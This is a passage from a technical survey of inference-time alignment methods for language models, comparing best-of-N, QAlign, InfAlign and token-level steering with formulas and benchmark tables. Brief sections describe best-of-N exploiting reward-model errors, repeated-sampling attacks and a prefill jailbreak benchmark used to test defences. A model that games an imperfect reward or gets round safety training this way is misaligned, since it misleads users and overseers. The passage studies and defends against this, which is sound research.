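Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for a single continuous output, the two policies are identical exactly when there is a highest score b and the share of base responses scoring below r is e^(β(r−b)/(N−1)). In the percentile formula, e^(βr) is then proportional to u^(N−1), so weighting by the reward and taking the best of N give the same density. With a vocabulary of separate tokens, the policies are no longer identical, but in the discrete version that they study, the divergence shrinks with the square of the vocabulary size.

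*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution, divided by the number of tokens m, falls to zero as m grows. The result assumes that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. It also assumes that the number of sampled responses grows as N = e^(mδ), where δ is the allowed divergence per token.

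Real language models do not choose their tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax the assumption of independence by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and they reach the same limit. They still require the reward to be a sum of local terms, which suits a penalty for repetition better than a judgement of whether an argument is coherent.

These theorems have limited practical use for two reasons. They concern divergence per token, so the total divergence between the policies can still grow with response length, provided it grows more slowly than the length. The number of draws also becomes prohibitive for long responses. At δ = 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response takes about 150 draws, but a 2,000-token response takes about 485 million.

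The numerical evidence for short outputs may therefore be more useful. Yang and colleagues generated base policies and rewards at random. With more than 1,000 options, best-of-N stayed within 0.01 nats of the matching tilted distribution for every N up to 1,000, and with fewer than 10 options it stayed within 0.5 nats. But random rewards are probably a favorable test, since the three-answer example suggests that the policies diverge when a few rare responses score far above the rest. Wang and colleagues, citing Mroueh and Nitsure, also caution that best-of-N need not approximate the tilted distribution at finite N.

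### Soft best-of-N

In best-of-N, N sets both the amount of computation and the strength of the steering, so using more computation also strengthens the steering, whether or not the developer wants that. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) work out which reward weight β makes a tilted distribution roughly match best-of-N when the scores are approximately normal. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a β of about 1.6 at N = 16, 2.2 at N = 64 and 3.1 at N = 1,024.

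Soft best-of-N gives the developer separate control over the two. It draws and scores N candidates as before, but then picks candidate i at random with probability

P(i) = e^(β·r_i) / (e^(β·r_1) + … + e^(β·r_N))

With candidates that score 3, 2.5, 1 and 0, and β = 1, the top candidate is picked 56% of the time and the runner-up 34%. Setting β to zero gives the base policy, and a very large β gives best-of-N. For any β in between, the result approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, because the candidates already appear in proportion to p(y) and the random pick weights each one by e^(βr).

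If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the remaining error satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_soft) ≤ sinh²(β/2) / N

where π* is the tilted distribution and sinh(x) = (e^x − e^−x)/2. At β = 2 and N = 16, the bound is 0.09 nats. At β = 10, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 draws. Strong steering is expensive because the tilted distribution then depends on rare, high-scoring responses, and a small set of candidates may contain none of them. The relative shortfall in expected reward also shrinks at least as fast as 1/N.

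*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* argues that the error cannot, in general, shrink faster than 1/N, but this seems too pessimistic. For two equally likely answers and a reward gap that triples the odds of the better one, direct calculation gives an error of 0.131 nats with one draw, 0.035 with two and 0.008 with four. Each doubling of N cuts the error to roughly a quarter, while a 1/N rate would only halve it.

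Wang and colleagues extend the method to tempered products by adding the term (α − 1)·log p(y) to each candidate's score β·r(y). This version needs the base policy's log-probabilities, which ordinary soft best-of-N does not. Best-of-Poisson, a variant from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, approximates the tilted distribution by drawing the number of candidates at random.

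### What whole-response sampling costs

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 8 trillion operations to write 500 tokens, and a reward model of the same size needs about as many to read them. Best-of-16 generates and scores 16 responses, so it takes 32 times the arithmetic of generating one response without scoring it.

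For comparison, Faria and Smith estimate that fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model on 271,000 preference pairs takes about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 500 tokens per response, the extra computation for best-of-16 would reach that amount after about 70,000 prompts, and for best-of-1,024 after about 1,100. These figures exclude training the reward model. A popular assistant would quickly receive more prompts than either number, but a preference that matters to only one user might never apply to even 1,100.

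The system can save computation by scoring unfinished responses at intervals and dropping the worst ones. If it starts with 64 candidates and discards half of those remaining after each quarter of the length, it generates as many tokens as 30 complete responses. Beirami and colleagues credit Sun and colleagues (2024) with using this method, called speculative rejection, to speed up best-of-N. However, a reward model trained on complete answers may misjudge an opening, causing the system to discard a response that starts slowly but would have ended well.

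Blockwise best-of-N draws N versions of the next block of text, keeps the best and continues from there. Suppose an answer has ten sentences and each comes out well half the time. Only 1 complete answer in 1,024 has ten good sentences, but a system that can judge sentences separately needs about two draws per sentence. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an N about ten times smaller than best-of-N needs on complete responses. The blockwise method depends on a reliable way to score unfinished text.

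The system can also draw responses one at a time and stop when one reaches a threshold score, a method that Beirami and colleagues analyse under the name "rewind-and-repeat". If a share w of base responses meets the threshold, this takes 1/w draws on average and moves log(1/w) nats from the base policy. If no scores tie, the chosen response outscores a fresh base response with probability 1 − w/2. To match best-of-16's 94% win rate, rewind-and-repeat needs 8.5 draws on average instead of 16, but it moves 2.14 nats from the base policy instead of 1.84. Getting the full saving in computation requires drawing responses one after another rather than in parallel, and a threshold that suits one prompt may be nearly unreachable on another.

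### Revising a response in a Markov chain

Every method so far that works with complete responses starts each new one from scratch, even if the previous attempt was good until its last sentence. A Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before it, can keep the good part. QAlign, the method of Faria and Smith, works as follows:

1. Draw a first response from the base policy.
2. Pick a random position in the current response and let the base policy rewrite everything after it.
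3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, e^(β(r_new − r_old)) · L_old/L_new), where L is a response's length in tokens. Otherwise keep the old version.
4. Return to step 2.

At equal length, the chain always accepts a version with a higher score, and at β = 1 it accepts one that scores a point lower 37% of the time. Accepting some lower-scoring versions lets it move on from a response that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The length ratio corrects for the lower chance of picking any given position in a longer response.

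After enough steps, the chain visits responses as often as the tilted distribution would produce them. QAlign does not need to compute the normalising constant, because acceptance depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, in which the constant cancels. The base policy's probabilities also cancel, because the base policy generated the new ending. QAlign can therefore run through an interface that hides token probabilities, as long as the interface lets the system supply the beginning of a response.

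Each step rewrites half of the response on average, so it takes less compute than a fresh draw. However, the steps must run in sequence, and correcting a mistake in the first sentence means discarding everything after it. Neighbouring versions also share their openings, so a long chain may contain far less variety than the same number of independent draws.

Extra steps bring QAlign's chain closer to a fixed target distribution, while extra draws in best-of-N make the chosen response more likely to exploit errors in the reward model. Faria and Smith tested this difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a reward model trained for the task. Best-of-N was ahead at first, but it began to make more errors as computation increased, while QAlign continued to improve. QAlign's advantage shrank on GSM-Symbolic, which alters the numbers in the problems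 and adds irrelevant clauses. The reward model was less reliable there, and with enough computation QAlign only matched a majority vote that didn't use the reward model.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty aims for the tilted distribution, which is the optimal trade-off. Yang and colleagues note that best-of-N often achieves a better trade-off in practice than models tuned by reinforcement learning. When it does, training must have fallen short of that optimum. Faria and Smith offer a plausible explanation. Training has to fit a single set of weights to every prompt, which requires compromises on each, while inference-time methods work on one prompt at a time.

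The main experiment compares the approaches on TÜLU 3, an open family of 8-billion-parameter models from 2024. The inference-time methods use the TÜLU 3 reward model to steer a version trained only on example answers. The baseline is the same model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward model and the DPO model learned from the same preference data. Every method draws 1,024 responses per question, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

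| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Reward-weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| QAlign with a vote | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO with a vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

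MATH500 contains harder mathematics problems, TruthfulQA contains misleading questions, and MMLU-Redux tests general and academic knowledge. IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. Its answers are open-ended, so its "vote" selects the response that shares the most wording with the others.

QAlign's 1.5-point lead over DPO comes mostly from TruthfulQA, without which the averages are 70.9 and 70.7. DPO is slightly ahead on three of the five tests, so steering roughly matched fine-tuning overall. Steering avoids training the policy but requires scoring responses for every question.

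The vote also accounts for much of QAlign's advantage over best-of-N. A plain majority vote, with no reward model, beats best-of-N by 8.8 points, and QAlign adds another 4.8. Best-of-N does badly here partly because picking the highest-scoring of 1,024 draws tends to select responses that an imperfect reward model overrates. It might have done better with a smaller N. These tests measure accuracy, so they don't show whether people would prefer the steered model's answers in open-ended conversation, which is what preference data are usually for.

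### Training the base policy for best-of-N

Fine-tuning and selection can also work together. Ordinary fine-tuning improves a single response, which is the wrong aim if the system will later choose among several. Suppose one policy always gives a 7-point answer, while a second gives a 9-point answer 30% of the time and a 4-point answer otherwise. On a single draw, the first policy is better, averaging 7 points against 5.5. With best-of-8, the second policy produces at least one 9-point answer 94% of the time, and the best of the eight averages 8.7.

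*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) trains the policy to account for the later selection step. It measures success by the inference-time win rate, which for best-of-N is how often the tuned policy's pick beats the original policy's when best-of-N is applied to both. It proves that the policy that best balances this win rate against a KL penalty is a tilted distribution for some altered reward. However, the altered reward depends on the policy it is supposed to produce, and solving for both together is impractical for a large model.

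Their practical method has three steps:

1. Calibrate the reward by replacing each score with its percentile among the base policy's responses to the same prompt.
2. Transform the percentile with a function chosen for the selection procedure.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the transformed reward with the usual KL penalty.

Calibration makes the function easier to design because percentiles are uniformly distributed for every prompt and reward model, at least when no two responses tie. A function that works well in a small simulation can therefore transfer to a real model. For best-of-N, it makes sense for the function to emphasise the highest percentiles, because the selection step discards mediocre responses anyway.

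The same method can defend against an attacker who asks repeatedly and keeps the most harmful answer. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, an attacker who asks 64 times has a 47% chance of getting at least one. Good average behaviour offers little protection against this, so training has to concentrate on the worst responses.

Balashankar and colleagues tested best-of-N on a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and on summaries of Reddit posts, and tested the repeated attack on a dataset about harmlessness. They report inference-time win rates 3–8% better than those of established fine-tuning methods, using a judge separate from the reward model used in training. The gain is useful but modest, and the developer must retrain the policy to get it, which gives up a main attraction of inference-time steering. The developer must also know the selection procedure in advance, because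 a policy that suits one procedure may not suit another, as with the erratic policy in the example above, which is the right choice for best-of-8 but not for a user who draws a single response.

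## Steering a language model token by token

Token-level steering changes the probability of each token before the model samples it, so a single pass can produce the steered response, whereas choosing among complete responses can only reject what the base policy has already written. Steering this way is hard because reward models usually score finished responses, but the system must choose each token before the rest of the response exists. Token-level methods differ mainly in how they estimate the reward an unfinished response will receive once complete.

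### The exact rule for the next token

The next-token rule stated earlier follows from adding up the tilted probabilities, p(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z, of all the responses that begin with some text s. The base probability of each one is p(s) times the probability of its ending, so the sum is

π*(s) = p(s) · E_p[e^(β·r(y)) | s] / Z

where E_p is again the average over the base policy's possible endings. Let V(s) be the logarithm of that average. Dividing the probability of s followed by a token a by the probability of s alone gives

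π*(a | s) = p(a | s) · e^(V(s, a) − V(s))

V is a value function that rates an unfinished response by the rewards it may later earn. Since V(s) is the same for every candidate token, the rule is equivalent to multiplying each base probability by e^V(s, a) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Given V, a system could sample from the tilted distribution exactly by writing a single response from left to right, without discarding any text. Computing V exactly is intractable for the reason given earlier, and estimating it by sampling takes a lot of computation. With 20 trial endings for each of 10 candidate tokens, a 200-token response would need 40,000 trial endings. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) credit Zhao and colleagues (2024) with an approximation that needs less computation. It learns a function for each prefix length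 and uses sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many responses in parallel and copies the promising ones.

### Guidance by average future reward

A simpler value function is the average reward the base policy would receive if it completed the partial response. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) multiply each token's base probability by e raised to β times this average. They prove that this rule is the unique best policy for an objective that adds the increase in average future reward from the next token and subtracts a penalty for KL divergence at that token only. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than one defined on whole responses.

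Under the exact rule, tokens with the same average reward can have different probabilities, and the gap grows with the spread of the rewards. Suppose the base policy gives tokens A and B a 50% chance each. Responses that start with A always earn a reward of 2, while those that start with B earn 0 or 4 with equal chance. Both average 2, so average-reward guidance leaves the choice at 50/50. With β = 1, the exact rule weights A by e² ≈ 7.4 and B by (e⁰ + e⁴)/2 ≈ 27.8, which gives B a 79% chance.

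The exact rule favours B because the steering continues after the first token. After choosing B, the system picks the 4-point ending 98% of the time, so B is worth about 3.9 points. The simple average is too low because it is B's expected score when the base policy finishes the response without steering.

In this example, average-reward guidance scores 2.96 points and the exact rule scores 3.52, but the exact rule also moves further from the base policy, by 0.66 nats instead of 0.30. Lowering β to about 0.6 for the exact rule makes the comparison fairer, because its tilted distribution then also moves 0.30 nats. At that setting the exact rule scores 3.07 points, only about 0.1 more than average-reward guidance.

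The rules agree more closely when steering is weak. At β = 0.1, the exact rule chooses B 50.5% of the time. As β grows, V divided by β moves from the average reward of the possible endings towards the reward of the best one. A value function that suits weak steering may therefore be wrong for strong steering, even if it predicts average rewards perfectly.

### Why rescaling at every token changes the result

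Another error appears when a system multiplies two models' probabilities at each token and rescales the products to sum to 1. For example, suppose a response consists of an opening word, X or Y, followed by one of two endings. The base policy and the preference policy each give X and Y a 50% chance. After X, the base policy gives the first ending 90% and the second 10%, while the preference policy does the reverse. After Y, both policies give the first ending 90%.

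Multiplying the probabilities of whole responses gives Y an 82% chance of being the first word, because any response that starts with X is unlikely under one of the models. Multiplying token by token leaves X and Y at 50% each, because both models give the two words equal probability and the calculation for the first word doesn't include the later words, where the models differ.

The rescaling causes the difference. A product over whole responses divides every response by the same constant, while the token-level version divides at each step by a constant that depends on the text so far. In the example, the constant for the ending is 0.18 after X and 0.82 after Y. Dividing by the smaller number restores the probability X should have lost. The exact rule avoids this because its factors, e^(V(s, a) − V(s)), already give probabilities that sum to 1 at every step.

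### Predicting the outcome from every prefix

One of the early token-level methods, *FUDGE* (2021), uses a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have a desired attribute. Following Bayes' rule, the system multiplies each token's base probability by the predicted chance that the text will have the attribute if that token comes next. Suppose the attribute is politeness and the base policy gives one token 70% and another 30%. If the classifier predicts a 20% chance of a polite text after the first token and an 80% chance after the second, the products are 0.14 and 0.24. Dividing each product by their sum gives the second token a probability of about 63%.

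FUDGE's rule is exact for a yes-or-no attribute. Under a hard filter, e^(β·r) is 1 for texts that pass and 0 for texts that fail, so its average is the probability of passing. FUDGE with a perfect classifier would therefore sample exactly from the filtered base policy, whereas guidance by average reward would still have an error with a perfect predictor.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) extends the idea to graded scores. It fine-tunes GPT-2 small on texts with known scores, training it to predict a text's final score from every prefix. The model learns to predict the average final score of the training texts that share a prefix. This may differ from the average score of the base policy's own continuations, since other writers may have produced the training texts.

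The method's main contribution is speed. Its reward model processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse its earlier computations when a token is added. With 20 candidates at each of 100 steps, it processes 2,000 new tokens. A reward model that processes text in both directions would have to reprocess the whole text for each candidate, a total of 101,000 tokens excluding the prompt.

### ARGS and the ordinary reward model

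Training a special predictor for prefixes takes work that Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, avoid. They take an ordinary reward model, which has learned from comparisons of complete responses, and apply it to unfinished ones. At each step, the system

1. takes the k tokens that the base policy considers most likely,
2. appends each one to the text so far and scores the result with the reward model, and
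3. chooses the token with the highest log p(a | s) + β·r(s, a), or samples in proportion to the exponential of this sum.

Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over a baseline that always picked the most likely token. In comparisons scored by GPT-4, ARGS's responses beat or tied the baseline's 64.33% of the time.

A percentage increase in reward has no fixed meaning because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary. The GPT-4 figure counts ties as successes, so two identical systems would score above 50% if the judge declared any ties. Still, the judge preferred the baseline in only about 36% of comparisons. ARGS can do worse than this under strong reward weights.

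### Controlled Decoding, by token and by block

Mudgal and colleagues train a separate model, called a prefix scorer, to predict the average future reward from a partial response. One version, CD-FUDGE, samples complete responses from the base policy, scores them, and trains the prefix scorer to predict each final score from every prefix. Another version, CD-Q, trains the prediction for each prefix towards the average prediction for its one-token extensions, weighted by the base policy's probabilities, because the true values are related in the same way. It trains only the final prediction towards the actual reward. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model wrote, but it needs the base policy's probabilities during training.

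They tested both with PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest model in a Google family from 2023, as the base policy and prefix scorer. The first test rewarded only the length of replies to Reddit conversations. Software can count tokens exactly, so reward error could not affect the result. At the same KL divergence from the base policy, token-level control produced longer replies than the fine-tuning methods did.

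Token-level control was less successful on Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. It brought little improvement over the baselines, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. The prefix scorers' accuracy may partly explain this. They matched human preferences between finished responses only about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Scorers that lose this much accuracy on complete responses are unlikely to be reliable after only a few words.

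Blockwise selection, the best-of-N variant described earlier, worked better. The prefix scorer chose among K continuations of up to 32 tokens at a time. On the length task, K = 6 matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence. The divergence bound helps explain this. Each choice among six blocks adds at most 0.96 nats, so three of them can move the policy about as far as one choice among 50 complete responses, which adds at most 2.93 nats.

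Blockwise control also substantially improved helpfulness and harmlessness, but it did not match best-of-N on either these or a summary test. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off. Choosing by preference score alone made responses longer, and a penalty that kept length constant lowered the win rate, so some of the apparent gain in quality may have come from the added length.

The prefix scorer also transferred to other base policies. Mudgal and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-XXS with larger models from the same family without retraining the scorer, and blockwise control performed about as well as best-of-N. When the base policy had already been fine-tuned with DPO, blockwise control performed as well with K = 8 as it did with K = 32 without DPO.

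Blockwise control lets the user see text sooner than best-of-N does, because the system can show the first block as soon as it has chosen it, while best-of-N has to finish all its candidates first. The two methods generate a similar amount of text for the same number of candidates. Mudgal and colleagues did not report running times, so we can't tell from their experiments how much waiting blockwise control saves.

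### GenARM and next-token rewards

*GenARM* (2024) builds the reward model as a second language model, which gives a probability q to every possible next token. As *PARM* explains, the reward of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

r(y) = log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

The reward model is trained on comparisons between complete responses, as usual. At inference time, the system multiplies the base policy's probability for each token by q^β, where q is the reward model's probability for that token, and rescales the products to sum to 1. If the base policy gives two tokens 60% and 40% while the reward model gives them 20% and 80%, the products at β = 1 are 0.12 and 0.32. After rescaling, the system chooses the second token about 73% of the time.

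GenARM's reward model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, whereas ARGS needs a separate score for each candidate token. GenARM therefore roughly doubles the arithmetic per token when the reward model is the same size as the policy, and adds less when the reward model is smaller.

In principle, such a reward model can represent the exact rule, because a suitable choice of q makes q^β proportional to e^V. But training on comparisons fits the rewards of complete responses rather than targeting that q. The system then multiplies and rescales at every token, as in the example with openings X and Y. *UniARM* (2026) develops this approach for several preferences at once.

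### Can a reward model judge half a response?

Rashid and colleagues object that methods such as ARGS rely on a reward model's scores for unfinished responses, which training does not determine. Comparing complete responses constrains their total rewards, but not how the reward accumulates from token to token. A reward model could therefore fit the training data perfectly while scoring every unfinished response as 0 and giving the entire reward at the last token. Steering with this model would leave the base policy unchanged until the final token.

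This argument is only about what the training loss permits. In practice, trained networks may well apply what they learned about complete responses to incomplete ones. A milder form of the objection applies to GenARM. Its token probabilities must sum to 1, so it can't score every token as 0, but it could still learn to put most of the difference in score between two responses on their last tokens.

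Rashid and colleagues ran a small test on 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They cut a quarter of the pairs to 25% of their length, a quarter to 50% and a quarter to 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people then chose the more promising summary in each pair. Excluding ties, the reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the pairs at those three lengths, and on 80% of the complete pairs. The pattern fits the objection, but with only ten pairs at each length it is weak evidence. People also find it hard to judge an unfinished summary, so their errors may explain some of the disagreement.

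Another option is to train the reward model on judgements of partial responses. Wu distinguishes outcome reward models, which evaluate a whole response, from process reward models, which evaluate its intermediate steps. Process reward models are better suited to reasoning problems, where a step can be right or wrong on its own, than to evaluating a token in the middle of a sentence.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model directly on prefixes. If people preferred one response to another, PARGS assumes that its first i tokens are also better than the other's first i tokens, for every i. With unlimited data, the gap between two prefix scores gives the odds that a response starting with one prefix is preferred to a response starting with the other. Rashid and colleagues prove that the resulting rule for each token is a ratio of two different tilted policies, one for prefixes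 of length i and one for length i − 1, so it still only approximates the tilted distribution over whole responses.

The evaluation compared average rewards on 100 prompts for each task, using a separate reward model to evaluate the results. The TL;DR dataset contains summaries of Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback contains general instructions.

| Method | TL;DR, GPT-2 Large | HH, Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B |
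|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding, by token | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

PARGS did best among the methods that write a single response with a fixed model, but its lead over ARGS on HH was far too small to be statistically significant. Best-of-10 was well ahead of PARGS on both dialogue tasks, HH and UltraFeedback. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, PARGS beat best-of-10 55% of the time on TL;DR, 36% on HH (with 11% ties) and 29% on UltraFeedback (with 19% ties).

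The average reward depended heavily on the steering strength, β. In a separate test on summaries with ten candidates per token, it rose from −0.02 at β = 0.5 to 3.88 at β = 2, then dropped to 2.65 at β = 2.5. Rashid and colleagues also tried English-to-German translation with Gemma 2B. Ordinary decoding scored 31.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while ARGS scored 29.4 and a greedy version of PARGS scored 33.2. The error margins were about 3.5 points, so none of these differences is convincing.

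### Scoring a prefix by its best ending

PARGS has its own weakness, which is that it can give an opening a low score because the dataset happens to contain many bad ways to continue it. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with three comparisons. In one, the best response beats a mediocre one. In the other two, the mediocre response beats poor responses that open with the same words as the best one. The shared opening has then won one comparison and lost two, so PARGS learns to score it 0.69 points below the mediocre response's opening.

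They make a similar complaint about Controlled Decoding. Suppose one opening leads to rewards of 6 or −6 with equal probability and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so average-reward guidance favours the second opening even though the best response starts with the first.

Their successor method, FaRMA, scores each prefix by the reward of its best possible ending. Searching for that ending would be impractical, so training alternates between two tasks. In the first, the reward model learns from comparisons of complete responses. In the second, it learns to match each prefix's score to the highest score among its one-token extensions, which takes little compute because the model scores every possible next token in one call. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no prefix can score higher than one that leads to the best response.

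Rashid and colleagues identify the problem correctly, but FaRMA goes too far if the goal is to sample from the tilted distribution. In the example, the exact values at β = 1 are 5.3 for the first opening and 4 for the second, so the exact rule also favours the first. But if the 6-point ending follows the first opening only once in 1,000 times, that opening's exact value falls to −0.9. The exact rule should then choose the second opening more than 99% of the time, assuming the base policy gives both openings equal probability. FaRMA would still score the openings at 6 and 4, and so favour the first for a 2-point gain that takes about 6.9 nats of divergence to secure. The exact V depends on the base policy because it accounts for how far steering must move from that policy to reach a good ending, whereas Rashid and colleagues argue that a value function should not depend on the base policy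 at all.

FaRMA's practical advantage is speed. The 2025 experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 TL;DR summaries and Pythia-2.8B for 50 HH dialogues.

| Method | TL;DR reward | TL;DR minutes | HH reward | HH minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled Decoding, by token | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
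| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |

CARDS (2024) accepts or rejects short segments of text instead of single tokens. FaRMA's reward is close to DPO's on both tasks, and it takes about two and a half times as long to run as the base policy, compared with roughly 13 to 16 times as long for the older token-level methods. Most of this difference comes from the number of model calls. For an average TL;DR summary, ARGS called the language model about 60 times and the reward model about 600 times, while FaRMA called each about 53 times.

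A smaller reward model requires less computation. On HH, a FaRMA model half the size of the base policy cut the time from 5 minutes to 3, but the reward fell from 1.80 to 1.41. In the 2024 experiments, the reward model was about a twentieth of the size of Llama-2-7B, and Rashid and colleagues estimated that ten candidates per token added only 47% to the arithmetic. That estimate seems too low because they counted only one new token per candidate, while their reward model, DeBERTa, is bidirectional and would normally have to process the whole text again each time.

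### Intervening only where the model is uncertain

Most tokens in a response are nearly forced by the text before them, so steering every token wastes effort. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, intervene only where the base policy is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is the average of −log p over the possible next tokens. A 90/10 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33 nats, while five equally likely tokens have 1.61. Their method, GGRO, works as follows:

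1. Let the base policy write until the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold, set at 1.5 or 2.0 depending on the task. The text written since the last such point forms a segment.
2. Calculate the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to the segment's tokens. This estimates how the score would change if a different token opened the segment.
3. Put the most promising token at the start and let the base policy rewrite the rest of the segment.
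4. Repeat up to eight times, keep the version with the highest reward, and move on to the next segment.

The gradient gives an estimate of how every token replacement would affect the reward from one backward pass through the reward model, so the method can find useful tokens that the base policy would rarely sample. The estimate is rough because it treats swapping one token for another as a small, smooth change. As printed, the formula would choose tokens estimated to lower the reward. This is presumably a sign error, since the method performs worse when Lin and Zhang remove the gradient.

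The main test paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a strong reward model of the same size. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests, and the attack starts the model's reply with a phrase agreeing to help. XSTest contains harmless requests that a cautious model may refuse, and MMLU-Pro contains difficult academic questions. The times are for 100 MMLU-Pro questions.

| Method | Successful HEx-PHI attacks | XSTest refusals | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes |
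|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 54.0% | 6.0% | 44.1% | – |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 54.0% | 367 |

GGRO's clearest gain is in resisting attacks. Best-of-64 can only choose among replies that the base policy generates after it has started to comply, and many of those will be harmful. GGRO can steer a reply away from harm with a token that the base policy would not usually choose. Removing the gradient raised the attack success rate from 26% to 38%.

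The gradient contributes much less on MMLU-Pro. GGRO without it still reached 52.9%, so most of the gain over the base policy comes from choosing the best of several segments. On helpfulness, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, preferred GGRO in 45.3% of comparisons with best-of-64 and best-of-64 in 44.7%.

Like ARGS, GGRO scores unfinished responses with a reward model trained on finished ones, so the same objection applies. Lin and Zhang answer it by citing the work on CARDS, which found that scores for segments with a complete meaning correlate strongly with the score of the final response, and that cutting at points of high entropy tends to produce such segments. This is a reasonable defence of scoring segments, but it would not justify scoring every token.

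Lin and Zhang describe the extra computation as minimal, but their timings do not include the unsteered model. GGRO takes nearly four minutes per MMLU-Pro question, which is fast only compared with the other steering methods. On shorter helpfulness dialogues, it took 252 minutes to generate 100 responses, longer than ARGS (212) or best-of-64 (201). Raising the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 reduced interventions, with nudging tokens falling from 9.7% to 6.3% of the text, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 26% to 38%.

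### Which results hold on newer models

Lin and Zhang retested ARGS on stronger models than those its developers had. It still improves on the base policy, at least with a good reward model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it outperformed the base policy on all five benchmarks. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a weaker reward model, it cut successful attacks only from 67.8% to 64.8%, and MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 39.5% to 37.3%.

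The early comparisons in which a token-level method beat best-of-N now look less reliable. On the 8-billion-parameter model, best-of-64 outperformed ARGS on every benchmark. It was also faster on two of the three tasks that Lin and Zhang timed, because it can generate its candidates in parallel, while ARGS needs scores from the reward model before it can add each token. PARGS's advantage over ARGS on TL;DR also shrank, from 0.79 points in 2024 to 0.10 in 2025, with standard errors of nearly 0.2 in the later test. The two tests used different reward models, so the gaps are not directly comparable, but the later one could easily be due to chance.

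Token-level Controlled Decoding has been more consistently weak. Mudgal and colleagues found that it helped little on HH, and in both later comparisons by Rashid and colleagues it gained less than ARGS on every task in the tables above.

Only one of these experiments uses a base model from 2025, Qwen3-8B. GGRO reduced successful attacks on it from 25% to 11%, while best-of-64 reduced them to 14%. That difference is three prompts out of 100 in a single run, and the test did not include ARGS or any other method that scores each token. Without steering, Qwen3-8B already resisted the attack more than twice as well as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so steering had less to correct. The 2025 and 2026 experiments also use models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how token-level steering would affect the much larger models that most people now use.

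## Combining several tuned models to adjust strength or serve several preferences

GenARM trains a model whose token probabilities serve as a reward, but a usable reward often exists already. Developers who fine-tune a language model on preferences usually keep the original version, and they publish both versions of many open models. The two versions' probabilities together define a reward for any text. Multiplying powers of those probabilities can strengthen, weaken or combine preferences without further training.

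### A tuned model as a reward model

Suppose fine-tuning turned the base policy p into a tuned policy q. If training fully solved the usual problem of maximising a reward r minus a KL penalty, then q is the tilted distribution:

q(y) = p(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Solving for the reward gives

β·r(y) = log( q(y) / p(y) ) + log Z

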